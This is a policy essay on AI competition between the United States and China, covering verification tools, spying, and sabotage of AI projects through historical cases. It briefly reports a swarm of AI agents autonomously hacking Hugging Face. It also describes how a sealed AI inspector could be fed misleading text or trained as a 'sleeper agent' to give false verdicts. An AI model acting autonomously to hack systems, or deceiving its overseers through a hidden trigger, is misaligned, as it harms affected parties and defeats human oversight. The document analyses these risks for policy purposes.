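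Agreed transparency addresses only part of the critics' argument. Covert access lets a rival watch the development of models and copy them, and transparency can replace only the watching. China would still lose the ability to copy models, which is its insurance against falling behind. In the formula for when an attack is worthwhile, transparency reduces V, the loss that the rival expects from being behind, and leaves the chance of theft low.

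### What to show and what to withhold

The most useful facts to share show what a project is for without helping anyone copy or disrupt it. They include the size of a training run, the purpose of the model, and whether people still direct the developer's research. A developer could also disclose its safety limits, such as the test results that would make it stop training.

The weights and the methods behind them have to stay secret, but the methods are harder to protect during an inspection. Floor plans and the names of key staff would help a saboteur, even though they reveal nothing about how to build a model.

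Test results are harder to classify because a low score for hacking ability would reassure a rival, while a high one might frighten it. Any honest disclosure could have either effect. If American companies are close to fully automating AI research, as many of their employees wrote in July 2026, a truthful declaration would confirm Beijing's fears. It might give the two governments time to bargain, but it would also give China time to attack. Transparency therefore works best when the leader has accepted some limit and can show that it is keeping to it.

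### The Coe and Vaynman trade-off

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such arrangements seldom come about. Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to arm less, but each needs to know that the other is complying. Monitoring that reveals enough to expose cheating may also show the other side where the inspected state is weak and how to attack it. If the least intrusive inspection that would prove compliance reveals more than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both governments want one.

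In a leading example, Iraq's government resisted intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because it feared that the inspectors would help the United States attack the regime.

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company will let AI systems conduct AI research without human direction, and China wants to check that a large American data center is complying. The figures below are invented.

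| What China gets | Chance of detecting a violation | Rise in the chance of successful theft or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the buildings and power supply | 10% | 0 points |
| Records of how many chips work together, and for how long | 40% | 2 points |
| Research code and logs, read by Chinese inspectors | 90% | 25 points |
| The same code and logs, read by a sealed AI inspector | 80% | 5 points |

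If China needs a 70% chance of detection and the United States will accept at most 10 points of added risk, only the sealed AI inspector satisfies both. The outside view and the chip records would not give China a high enough chance of detection, and the United States would refuse to let Chinese inspectors read the code. But if China thought that dominance would take many years, it might accept a 40% chance of detection, and the chip records would be enough.

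The example also suggests that security can make openness less risky. If the data center were hardened enough that Chinese inspectors added only 8 points of risk, Washington could let them in. Hardening would protect weights better than methods, which an inspector could remember.

### The Open Skies precedent

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries eventually signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002.

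The treaty dealt with Coe and Vaynman's problem by limiting the cameras' resolution. A member could fly an unarmed aircraft over any part of another member's territory with 72 hours' notice. The photographs could show details down to about 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse to reveal many technical secrets. Officers from the observed country were on board, and every member could obtain copies of the pictures. Members carried out more than 1,500 flights.

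The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia left the following year. The United States complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. It also complained that Russia was using its own flights to map American infrastructure that it might attack, even though the treaty limited the cameras on board.

An AI agreement could allow inspections at short notice, as the treaty does, and let the inspecting state choose the site. The treaty's limit on detail is harder to copy. A tank is still recognizable in a blurred photograph, but there is no obvious way to remove detail from a research log so that it hides the method under study and still proves human control.

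### Declarations and sealed inspectors

The simplest tool is a list in which each government declares every data center above an agreed size, with its location, owner, number of chips and main purpose, and reports changes. The other side would check the list against satellite pictures, power use and chip sales, and a large site missing from it would itself be evidence of cheating. The list could not show what the chips are doing. Nuclear treaties have used such lists for decades, so governments could start one quickly, but the United States and China have no such arrangement for AI.

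As part of MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using a sealed AI inspector to look inside a data center. The two governments would first agree on a question, such as whether people approve each major step of the research, and on an AI model to answer it. They would install the model on an isolated machine at the data center, where it would read the code and logs. It would report only one of a few agreed answers, and the logs would not leave the data center. A daily yes-or-no answer would release 365 bits of information a year, while a frontier model's weights take up trillions of bits.

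Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because measuring a warhead's radiation closely enough to prove it is genuine can reveal its design. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on "information barriers", which take the measurement inside a closed system and show only a green or red light. No arms treaty has put one into routine use.

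AI inspectors are even less mature. Models can read far more code than a human team could, but the inspected state controls the building and could supply false logs or add text designed to mislead the model. Either government might also suspect the other of training the inspector to give a false verdict in certain cases, much as researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI inspector could withstand a state determined to fool it.

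### Guarantees built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would make false logs harder to produce. Each AI chip would carry a small extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove facts about how the chip had been used, for example that it had not taken part in any training run above an agreed size. It could also enforce limits on the chip's future use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out what rival governments would need before they could trust such a device.

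The two blocs would first have to agree on a design for the device. Each would worry about hidden weaknesses, and Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the American NSA deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One solution is to pass everything through two processors, one made by each bloc, and to lock the device if their outputs differ. Another is for each bloc to build the enclosures around the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to open.

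Representatives of both sides would then watch production, and an international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centers. Inspectors would also take about one in every thousand finished devices apart. If a cheat slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^n

The chance that sampling catches at least one compromised chip is 63% if there are 1,000 of them, about 10% if there are 100, and 0.1% if there is only one. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a model might take only one. Sampling is therefore a much better check on forbidden training than on theft, so a developer using these chips would still have to harden its security.

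Aarne and Petrie think that governments could expand a basic version of the mechanism fairly quickly but would need longer to make it highly reliable. Its use between rival states is still only a proposal. Many commercial chips already contain security modules, but their makers designed them to resist much weaker opponents. Existing chips that lack the mechanism would need separate monitoring.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best chip American export policy lets China buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own. The less China depends on American chips, the less Washington could learn from guarantees built into them. Both countries would have to build these guarantees into chips they make themselves.

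### The US–China channel

Notifications and hotlines need no new technology. A government might announce a large training run in advance, as nuclear powers announce missile tests, or call the other side when something goes wrong. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says such a system would need designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures (quoted in Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Sun thinks both sides would only have to recognize shared vulnerabilities, and would not have to trust each other first.

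An incident from July 2026 shows how agreed transparency might help. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar swarm had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken the break-in for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning could have prevented a mistaken response, if Beijing believed it.

The two governments have agreed to set up such a channel. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi told officials to arrange further talks on AI. Chinese officials describe a session in September as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was part of the two countries' trade consultations in the United States. At the meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.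 Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks.

Later that month, after the leaders met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements. The main difference is that the White House statement uses "super intelligence" where Beijing's uses "AI". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

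In November Bessent described a somewhat broader purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This would be agreed transparency about safety methods, but neither government would learn from it what the other was training.

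The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump told NBC that both favored at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an agreement to draft an action plan for "strategic stability". Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip restrictions again, this time including overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

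The channel has produced promises and a schedule of meetings. Neither government appears to have announced that the alert system is running, and nothing they have published provides for declared data centers or inspections. Neither government can check whether the other keeps its promise about military decisions.

A working hotline might not be enough in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. They also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who points out that the plan leaves out the companies that build the models. He expects the plan to do little to reduce competition. That may not matter much for accidents, but it matters more for the fear of being left permanently behind, which an incident hotline doesn't address.

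### Promising not to exploit a lead

A rival that knew exactly what the United States was building might still fear how it would use the result. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They call such a use of AI "trampling". The restraint they describe does not require the United States to slow down. They present it as one option worth comparing with others.

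A promise is credible if the other side expects the promiser to keep it. Patell and Guest describe two ways the United States could make its promise credible. It could send costly signals, which are actions that would hurt a government planning to break its word. Or it could offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible.

Costly signals come in four kinds. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss if it breaks a promise, for instance by making the promise in public. It pays sunk costs immediately, whatever happens later, and installment costs over time. It also pays reducible costs immediately, but can recover some of the money later, depending on what it does.

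Powerful AI weakens all of these. Suppose a government would lose 20 points in reputation by breaking a public promise. If it would gain 15 points by breaking its word, it keeps the promise. If AI raises the gain to 500, an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then ignore it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The government also can't count on its own voters to make the promise binding, since they might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary.

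Intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A new president may not share the old one's aims, and a president who meant the promise may think differently once dominance is within reach. Even if a signal proved the present government's good faith, rivals could infer little from it about the government in office when the AI is ready.

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States probably couldn't fully reassure a rival that was sure of both its coming dominance and its hostility. Real governments are less certain. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample China. Suppose that trampling would cost China 100, and that a preventive attack would cost it 10 and would certainly work. China then attacks if

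a × b × c × 100 > 10

where a, b and c are the probabilities it gives to those three claims, each assuming the ones before it. If it is certain of the first two, the United States must convince it that c is below 0.1. If it puts a at 0.5 and b at 0.6, peace requires only that c be below a third.

The type shift problem limits how low c can go. If China thinks there is a 20% chance that a later American government would turn aggressive, no signal from the present one can bring c below 0.2. That is low enough if China is uncertain that AI can bring dominance, but too high if China is certain. Restraint is therefore most useful early, while China still has doubts.

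Patell and Guest sketch measures that the United States could begin without major technical breakthroughs. It could pursue diplomacy and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. It could also change who controls powerful AI systems inside the government, what rules govern their use, and how the country authorizes war. More speculative proposals include escrow arrangements and AI capabilities that degrade automatically.

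Most of these are American rules that a later administration could change. Model specifications are also hard for outsiders to check, since China would need to know which model the Pentagon was running. A credible version would need the same inspectors or chip guarantees, which are not yet ready.

The companies also could not make these promises alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the best human Go players, and Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A pledge by Anthropic or OpenAI might therefore mean little to the Chinese government unless the US government backed it.

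### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Frelinger and Mueller propose making each government's safety depend less on what it knows about the other. In their April 2026 AGI Rideout strategy, they identify the main danger as an all-out race driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will keep an overwhelming advantage. They take inspiration from developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Riding out a nuclear attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. A country with missiles hidden on submarines can do this, so it doesn't need to fire at the first sign of danger.

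A resilient AI industry would similarly give the United States room for error in judging China's progress. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible.

Resilience reassures the country that adopts it. To reassure China, the strategy would have to work for China as well, and Washington would have to accept a Chinese AI industry and nuclear force that it could not disable. American resilience alone might even alarm Beijing, for the same reason that the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. But spare data centers and backup power look much less threatening than a missile shield, and agreed visits could help show that the preparations were defensive.

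### Cheating and secret projects

Even excellent inspections at a declared data center can miss a project elsewhere. If inspectors would detect 80% of violations at declared sites but intelligence agencies would find only 20% of secret sites, a government that wants to cheat will build a secret site, and the agreement's real detection rate is 20%. Extending coverage to more sites is then worth more than improving inspections at known ones.

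Aarne and Petrie propose tracking chips from the factory, so that anyone building a large secret stock would have to divert chips or manufacture them in secret. They also expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations and reporting them to the international body. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape tracking, but argue that this would probably not matter for the most powerful models. That assumption was fair in 2025, but it becomes weaker as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. A government could also copy an approved model to a secret site and use it for forbidden research, which takes less equipment than training a model from scratch.

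Detected violations must also have consequences. Aarne and Petrie assume that the other side could deter violations by threatening to retaliate. If the retaliation were sabotage, agreed transparency would depend partly on the threats it was meant to make unnecessary. Trade penalties would be safer but might not deter a state that expected cheating to bring it dominance.

### Why a leader would share anything

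Cheating is a problem only once an agreement exists, and the country that is ahead may see no reason to sign one. It would give its rival more valuable information than it received in return. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

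Patell and Guest answer that the leader would be acting for its own benefit, since even a war it could win would be extremely damaging to it. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. The leader may also gain in smaller ways. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials argue that safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

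How much the leader should share depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose an attack would cause it 100 units of harm, and a disclosure would halve the chance of one but give away information worth 3 units. If the chance is 2%, the disclosure reduces the expected harm by only 1 unit, so the leader should refuse. If the chance is 10%, it reduces the expected harm by 5 units, so the leader should agree. Incident alerts give away almost nothing, so they can be worthwhile even when an attack seems unlikely, which fits what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far.

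Inspections cost more, and a leader that sees little danger today will probably put them off. But trusted chips and AI inspectors would take years to develop, while fears of attack could grow within months if AI systems began designing their successors. The two governments could reduce the risk that the tools come too late by developing and testing them together now, before either has agreed to let the other use them.

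## Whether spying on a rival's AI projects prevents attacks

Until AI inspectors or trusted chips are ready, a government has to spy on a rival's AI project to know what is happening inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose security strong enough to keep out a superpower, partly because a rival that can't see what a project is doing may assume the worst. If they are right, such security could provoke even a rival that never hoped to steal anything.

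### How knowledge can calm or alarm a rival

In the papers by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Kreps fears a long period of uncertainty before AGI, which she estimates could last 15 to 30 years. She argues that a state unable to tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume it isn't, and may strike early to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. She blames this kind of uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She would even accept a faster race if governments could follow one another's progress.

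Spying can supply some of that clarity and give early warning. A government that expects to hear about a dangerous project months before it is finished can wait before deciding whether to attack. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and then put the technology to better use. An attack would disrupt that plan. But the plan depends on copying the technology as well as watching its development, so it better supports the view that the chance to steal AI discourages attacks than the view that knowing about a rival's progress does.

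Kreps's argument works only if what spies discover is less alarming than what their government would otherwise assume. If Chinese spies found that American AI systems were designing their successors, the discovery would confirm Beijing's fears, and the spies might also learn details useful for sabotage. Kreps relies on published test results, estimates of computing power and companies' own disclosures, so her case is stronger for agreed transparency than for covert access.

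### When spying prevents an attack

Suppose, using invented figures, a state attacks if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival is about to gain dominance. Its spies detect a real threat 80% of the time, and when there is no threat, they raise a false alarm 10% of the time.

A state that starts with a belief of 30% attacks for certain if it has no spies. If it has them, the chance of an alarm is

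0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

After an alarm, the state puts the chance that its rival is dangerous at 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%, and attacks. After a quiet report, it puts that chance at 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9%, and doesn't attack. Spying therefore cuts the chance of an attack from 100% to 31%, and the chance of an attack on a harmless rival from 70% to 7%.

A state that initially believes there is a 10% chance that its rival is dangerous never attacks without spies. With spies, the chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. An alarm raises the state's belief to 47%, which is enough to make it attack. It therefore attacks 17% of the time, and more than half of those attacks hit a harmless rival.

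| Belief before spying | Without spies | With spies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 4% to 25% | Never attacks | Attacks after an alarm |
| 25% to 60% | Always attacks | Attacks only after an alarm |
| Above 60% | Always attacks | Always attacks |

Spying therefore prevents attacks by states that are already fairly suspicious, but causes some attacks by states that are only mildly worried. It can't make a rational state less suspicious on average. In the first case, the beliefs of 77% and 9%, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 30%.

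A state is less likely to attack a harmless rival if its spies can report repeatedly rather than once. Suppose the state that started at 10% waits for a second, independent report. If only one of the two reports is an alarm, its belief that the rival is dangerous ends up at about 16%, which is too low for it to attack. It therefore attacks only after two alarms, which happens about 7% of the time, and its chance of attacking a harmless rival falls from 9% to about 1%. With enough reports, either state would attack only when the danger was real. Better spying can't prevent those attacks, and may make them more effective.

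Hardening can change a rival's behavior without blinding it completely. Suppose it cuts the detection rate from 80% to 30% and raises the false-alarm rate to 20%. Even when its spies report nothing, the more suspicious state sees a 27% chance that the threat they are looking for exists, so it attacks whatever they report. The less suspicious state never attacks, because it puts that chance at only 14% even after an alarm.

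The leader is worst off when hardening also makes the rival more suspicious. If Beijing took a sudden lockdown of American laboratories as a sign that something important was under way, its belief might rise from 10% to 30% just as its spies lost access. In this example, it would then attack, though it would have held back if the laboratories had always been closed to it.

### What a discovered spy looks like

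The example also leaves out the state being spied on, which may find the spies. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains why such a discovery is especially dangerous in computer networks. A damaging cyberattack usually requires the attacker to get into the target's network beforehand, study it and build a weapon to fit, so a government that only wants the option of attacking later has to break in now.

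Governments also break into foreign networks to defend their own. The American NSA once traced a group of Chinese hackers to five of the computers they worked from. Buchanan writes that it found, among other things, the source code of the hackers' tools and information about their future targets, such as biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use this to block the next intrusions. But if the Chinese had discovered the NSA in their machines, they could easily have taken it for the start of an attack.

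Defense One (2017) applies the same reasoning to American implants in Russian networks. Even if one president meant them only for defense, a later one could use them to do damage. Russia would therefore have reason to respond with "defensive" measures that threatened the United States.

A spy who can watch a training run from inside a developer's systems may also be able to corrupt it. If an American company found Chinese intruders there during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington could not quickly tell whether they had come to watch or to sabotage. Critics of hardening tend to overlook that covert access that reassures Beijing can alarm Washington. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's argument, lists better basic defenses among his remedies, since they close off weaknesses and make intruders easier to expel. In this respect, hardening makes both states safer.

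The danger that a state will mistake spying for an imminent attack and strike first is so far mostly theoretical. States have broken into one another's networks for decades, but no great power is publicly known to have struck first for this reason.

Satellites avoid much of this problem. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) studied pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 and found that serious military disputes were significantly less likely when either state had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was strongest when both had them. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke explain that satellites work even when the target knows about them, because a state that knows it is being watched may give up plans for a surprise attack. But revealing secrets from an agent or a hacked computer lets the victim fix the weakness, so a government is tempted to save them for use in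 an attack.

The statistics control for military power, alliances, distance and existing rivalries. But satellites spread over the same decades as nuclear arsenals, and among many of the same states, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace is due to satellites. If the explanation is right, securing the weights would not affect the kind of spying that calms rivals most.

### The missile gap

American fears about Soviet missiles show that better information can change a great deal. According to David (2020), before the US had satellites, its intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough, including the first tests of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing these missiles, and many Americans concluded that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

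The United States did not know how large the Soviet ICBM force was. In 1960 the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Bird notes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that there was little evidence for either figure, and that the Air Force stood to gain a larger budget from a larger threat. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* volume includes a warning that a Soviet force of the largest projected size could, by about mid-1961, severely damage most American bomber bases in its first salvo.

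Photographs from the U-2 spy plane had already disproved an earlier fear about Soviet bombers, but they couldn't settle the question of missiles. They covered the test sites but missed most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed the weapons. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, and a summit in Paris collapsed. That August, the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

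Even then, the Americans had to show that missiles were absent, and a photograph of an empty forest ruled them out only in that forest. More satellite passes and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, gradually narrowed the possibilities. By September 1961, the estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) was down to 10–25 launchers. The agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and the Air Force still believed there were about 50 launchers. By 1962, American intelligence had found only six ICBMs, according to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023).

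Muszyński-Sulima concludes that satellites ended serious talk in Washington of a preventive strike, but *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) suggests that this is too simple. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed planning for a limited nuclear first strike on the handful of Soviet ICBMs in case fighting broke out. Having so few missiles made the Soviets less frightening, but it also made such a strike easier to imagine. Later that month General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, advised President Kennedy that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key targets.

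Some officials also saw an opportunity in the American lead. According to The American Prospect (1994), some Air Force and CIA leaders at a July 1961 briefing for Kennedy apparently believed that the United States would have enough missiles for a successful first strike in late 1963. Kennedy instead looked for ways to avoid war. In October his deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States did not believe Soviet boasts and could destroy any country that attacked it.

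The case supports the view that good intelligence can correct an exaggerated fear. But in 1961 the United States learned that it was ahead, whereas China would probably learn from spying on American AI companies that it was behind. China would be closer to the position of the Soviet Union, whose weakness Gilpatric made public that year. Khrushchev did not launch a preventive war, but in 1962 he put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and historians often count the exposed imbalance among his reasons.

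### Iraq without inspectors

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British air strikes. For almost four years afterward, American analysts had to rely largely on satellite pictures, defectors and old inspection records. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles, because Iraq had got rid of them in the 1990s.

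The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 even though weapons inspectors had returned in November 2002. In less than four months, they carried out more than 700 inspections and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programs. The invasion is therefore an imperfect example of what critics of hardening seem to fear, which is that a state will lose its view of a rival, assume the worst and attack.

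In the worked example, a state ignores quiet reports if its belief starts above 60%, and American leaders may have been that sure. They may also have discounted the reports because they expected Iraq to hide its weapons well. In 1991, inspectors had uncovered a nuclear program much larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Or they may have wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons, in which case no inspection would have satisfied them. Continuous access from 1998 might have kept suspicion from growing so strong, but a few months of renewed access came too late.

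Iraq's fear that inspectors would help its enemies had some basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Unlike China, Iraq could not retaliate against the American homeland with nuclear weapons, so the case is better evidence of how beliefs form than of how readily a state would act on them against the United States.

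### What hardening the weights would hide

A rival can learn a good deal about an AI project without getting inside it.

| What a rival wants to observe | What it would learn | Effect of securing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, from satellites | Their location, size and growth | None |
| Power use | Roughly how much computing is going on | None |
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a company will soon have | None |
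| Published research | Methods the company is willing to share | None, unless it also publishes less |
| Released models | What the company could do some months ago | None |
| Algorithmic advances | How much the company gets out of its chips | Little, unless it also protects its research |
| Internal models | What the company can do now | Hard to test without stealing them |

Kreps thinks tracking chips and electricity could help verify what AI developers are doing. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect other governments to notice any breakthrough toward AGI, since private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. But they add that a state could hide military work behind this visible commercial activity, because the same systems serve both purposes.

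Outside evidence can narrow down what a project might be doing, but often can't show exactly what it is. Suppose a company's data centers draw 1,000 megawatts, and a rival estimates from the company's sales that serving customers takes about 600. The other 400 could be used to train a new model, run thousands of automated researchers, or serve customers the rival didn't know about. The power figures also wouldn't reveal the algorithmic advances that worry Arnold.

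A rival that stole a model could answer some of these questions by testing it directly, which reveals more than a spy's description or a partial set of test scores. Securing the weights denies the rival both that information and the model's capabilities. But the rival keeps most of its other sources inside the company unless the company's security approaches SL5.

The loss would probably make little difference to Beijing's behavior today. If Mazarr is right that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, China is like the state that starts well below the threshold for attack, and it would hold back even without spies. It would need them more if new American models improved so quickly that Chinese leaders suspected an intelligence recursion. They would then want to know whether people still directed the research, which they could not learn from satellite pictures or electricity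 records.

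## Whether sabotage can take the place of theft

If China's leaders suspected an intelligence recursion and could neither inspect nor steal the model, they might try to slow the American project down. Critics of securing models against theft expect a rival that can't steal them to turn to sabotage, but sabotage is a poor replacement for theft because it slows the victim without making the rival any stronger.

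Suppose China is six months behind the United States. A successful theft would let it catch up at once. To catch up through sabotage, it would have to stop American progress completely for six months while developing the models it lacks.

A saboteur also has to succeed against more targets than a thief does. The leading American developers are within a few months of one another, so stealing from any one of them is enough to catch up, but stopping only one leaves the others to carry on. If China had an independent 50% chance of success against each of three developers, it would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5^3) of stealing from at least one, but only a 12.5% chance (0.5^3) of disrupting all three. The real difference is probably smaller, because the developers share chip suppliers and cloud providers, and an attack on a shared supplier or provider could slow several developers.

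### What each option requires and brings

| | Stealing the weights | Covert sabotage | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Inside the developer's systems, with a way to get terabytes out | Inside the developer's systems or a supplier's, for long enough to change something | The site's location and a weapon that can reach it |
| Delay to the leader | None | Days to months | Months or longer at the site hit |
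| Deniability | Good if nobody notices the copying | Good while the damage looks like an accident | Poor for missiles, better for a few small drones |
| Gain to the attacker | A model it can use and improve | Time | Time |

The more delay a saboteur causes, the harder it is to pass the sabotage off as an accident. Large training runs often fail on their own. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, yet the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful work. Engineers might put a few extra failures down to bad luck, but those would barely delay the company. If there were enough failures to cause a serious delay, somebody would start looking for the cause. Quietly corrupting the model could waste more time if the developer's routine tests missed the change for weeks.

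A state may also want to use theft and sabotage together. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a scenario that American national security professionals considered a real possibility. In this scenario, a US laboratory gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, then deniably sabotages the laboratory while Chinese companies finish the work.

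Sabotage is more valuable in this sequence because the theft comes first. If China is six months behind and steals the model, delaying the American project by three months puts China three months ahead, whereas without the theft the same delay leaves it three months behind. Securing the model against theft therefore removes the chance to overtake as a motive for sabotage. A state that only wanted to avoid domination might still consider a three-month delay worthwhile.

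### The heavy-water campaign in Norway

During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water, for a nuclear reactor. Nearly all of their supply came from one plant, at Vemork in occupied Norway. A British raid in November 1942 failed when the soldiers' gliders crashed. On the night of February 27–28, 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the plant's equipment for concentrating heavy water and destroyed about 500 kilograms of it. They killed nobody, and they left a British submachine gun behind so that the Germans would not punish local people.

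By April the Germans had repaired the plant and strengthened its defenses. British planners thought a second raid would be extremely difficult, so in November more than 140 American bombers attacked instead. Most of their roughly 700 bombs missed the plant, and about 20 Norwegian civilians died. But the Germans gave up production there and tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake, killing 18 people.

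The Allies switched from a covert raid to an air attack because the plant's defenses had improved, as the substitution argument predicts. But they were already at war with Germany, so bombing the plant added little risk of escalation. A state at peace with its rival would run a much greater risk of escalation by doing the same.

The 1943 raid by itself deprived Germany of a few months' supply of heavy water. The campaign achieved more because the Allies kept attacking for a year and Germany had no other large source. But Germany probably would not have built a bomb anyway. In 1942, unknown to the Allies, the German army had concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war and had reduced its support for the research.

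### Stuxnet

Most specialists attribute Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. International inspectors' records show that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 and early 2010. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that officials in the Obama administration estimated the delay to Iran's program at 18 months to two years.

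Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, disputed this in 2013. The inspectors' figures showed that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposedly destroying it. Barzashka argued that the attack may even have helped Iran, because its discovery made the Iranians more careful about security.

Iran might have expanded faster without Stuxnet, so the growth in capacity does not prove that the worm failed. But the number of broken machines can hardly account for a two-year delay. About a tenth of Iran's centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, so the worm destroyed roughly as many as Iran would have lost in a year anyway. Any longer delay would have had to come mostly from confusion, as engineers searched for a fault they could not find and hesitated to install more machines.

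AI developers could lose time in the same way. A company that found one altered file might spend weeks checking the rest before it trusted its systems again. It would recover from the damage more easily than Iran, which had to make its centrifuges under sanctions, because a developer can restore software from a clean copy and rent chips from another company.

### What hardening blocks and leaves open

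Many measures against theft also hinder saboteurs. According to Lawfare, staff screening, checks on incoming hardware and rules on access to data centers would make it harder for an adversary to get in and tamper with the equipment.

| Route to disruption | Effect of security close to SL5 | Visibility of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Blocks most attempts | Low |
| Network intrusion | Blocks most attempts | Low |
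| Tampering with parts before delivery | Blocks some attempts | Low |
| Withholding parts | None | Low, since it looks like a commercial delay |
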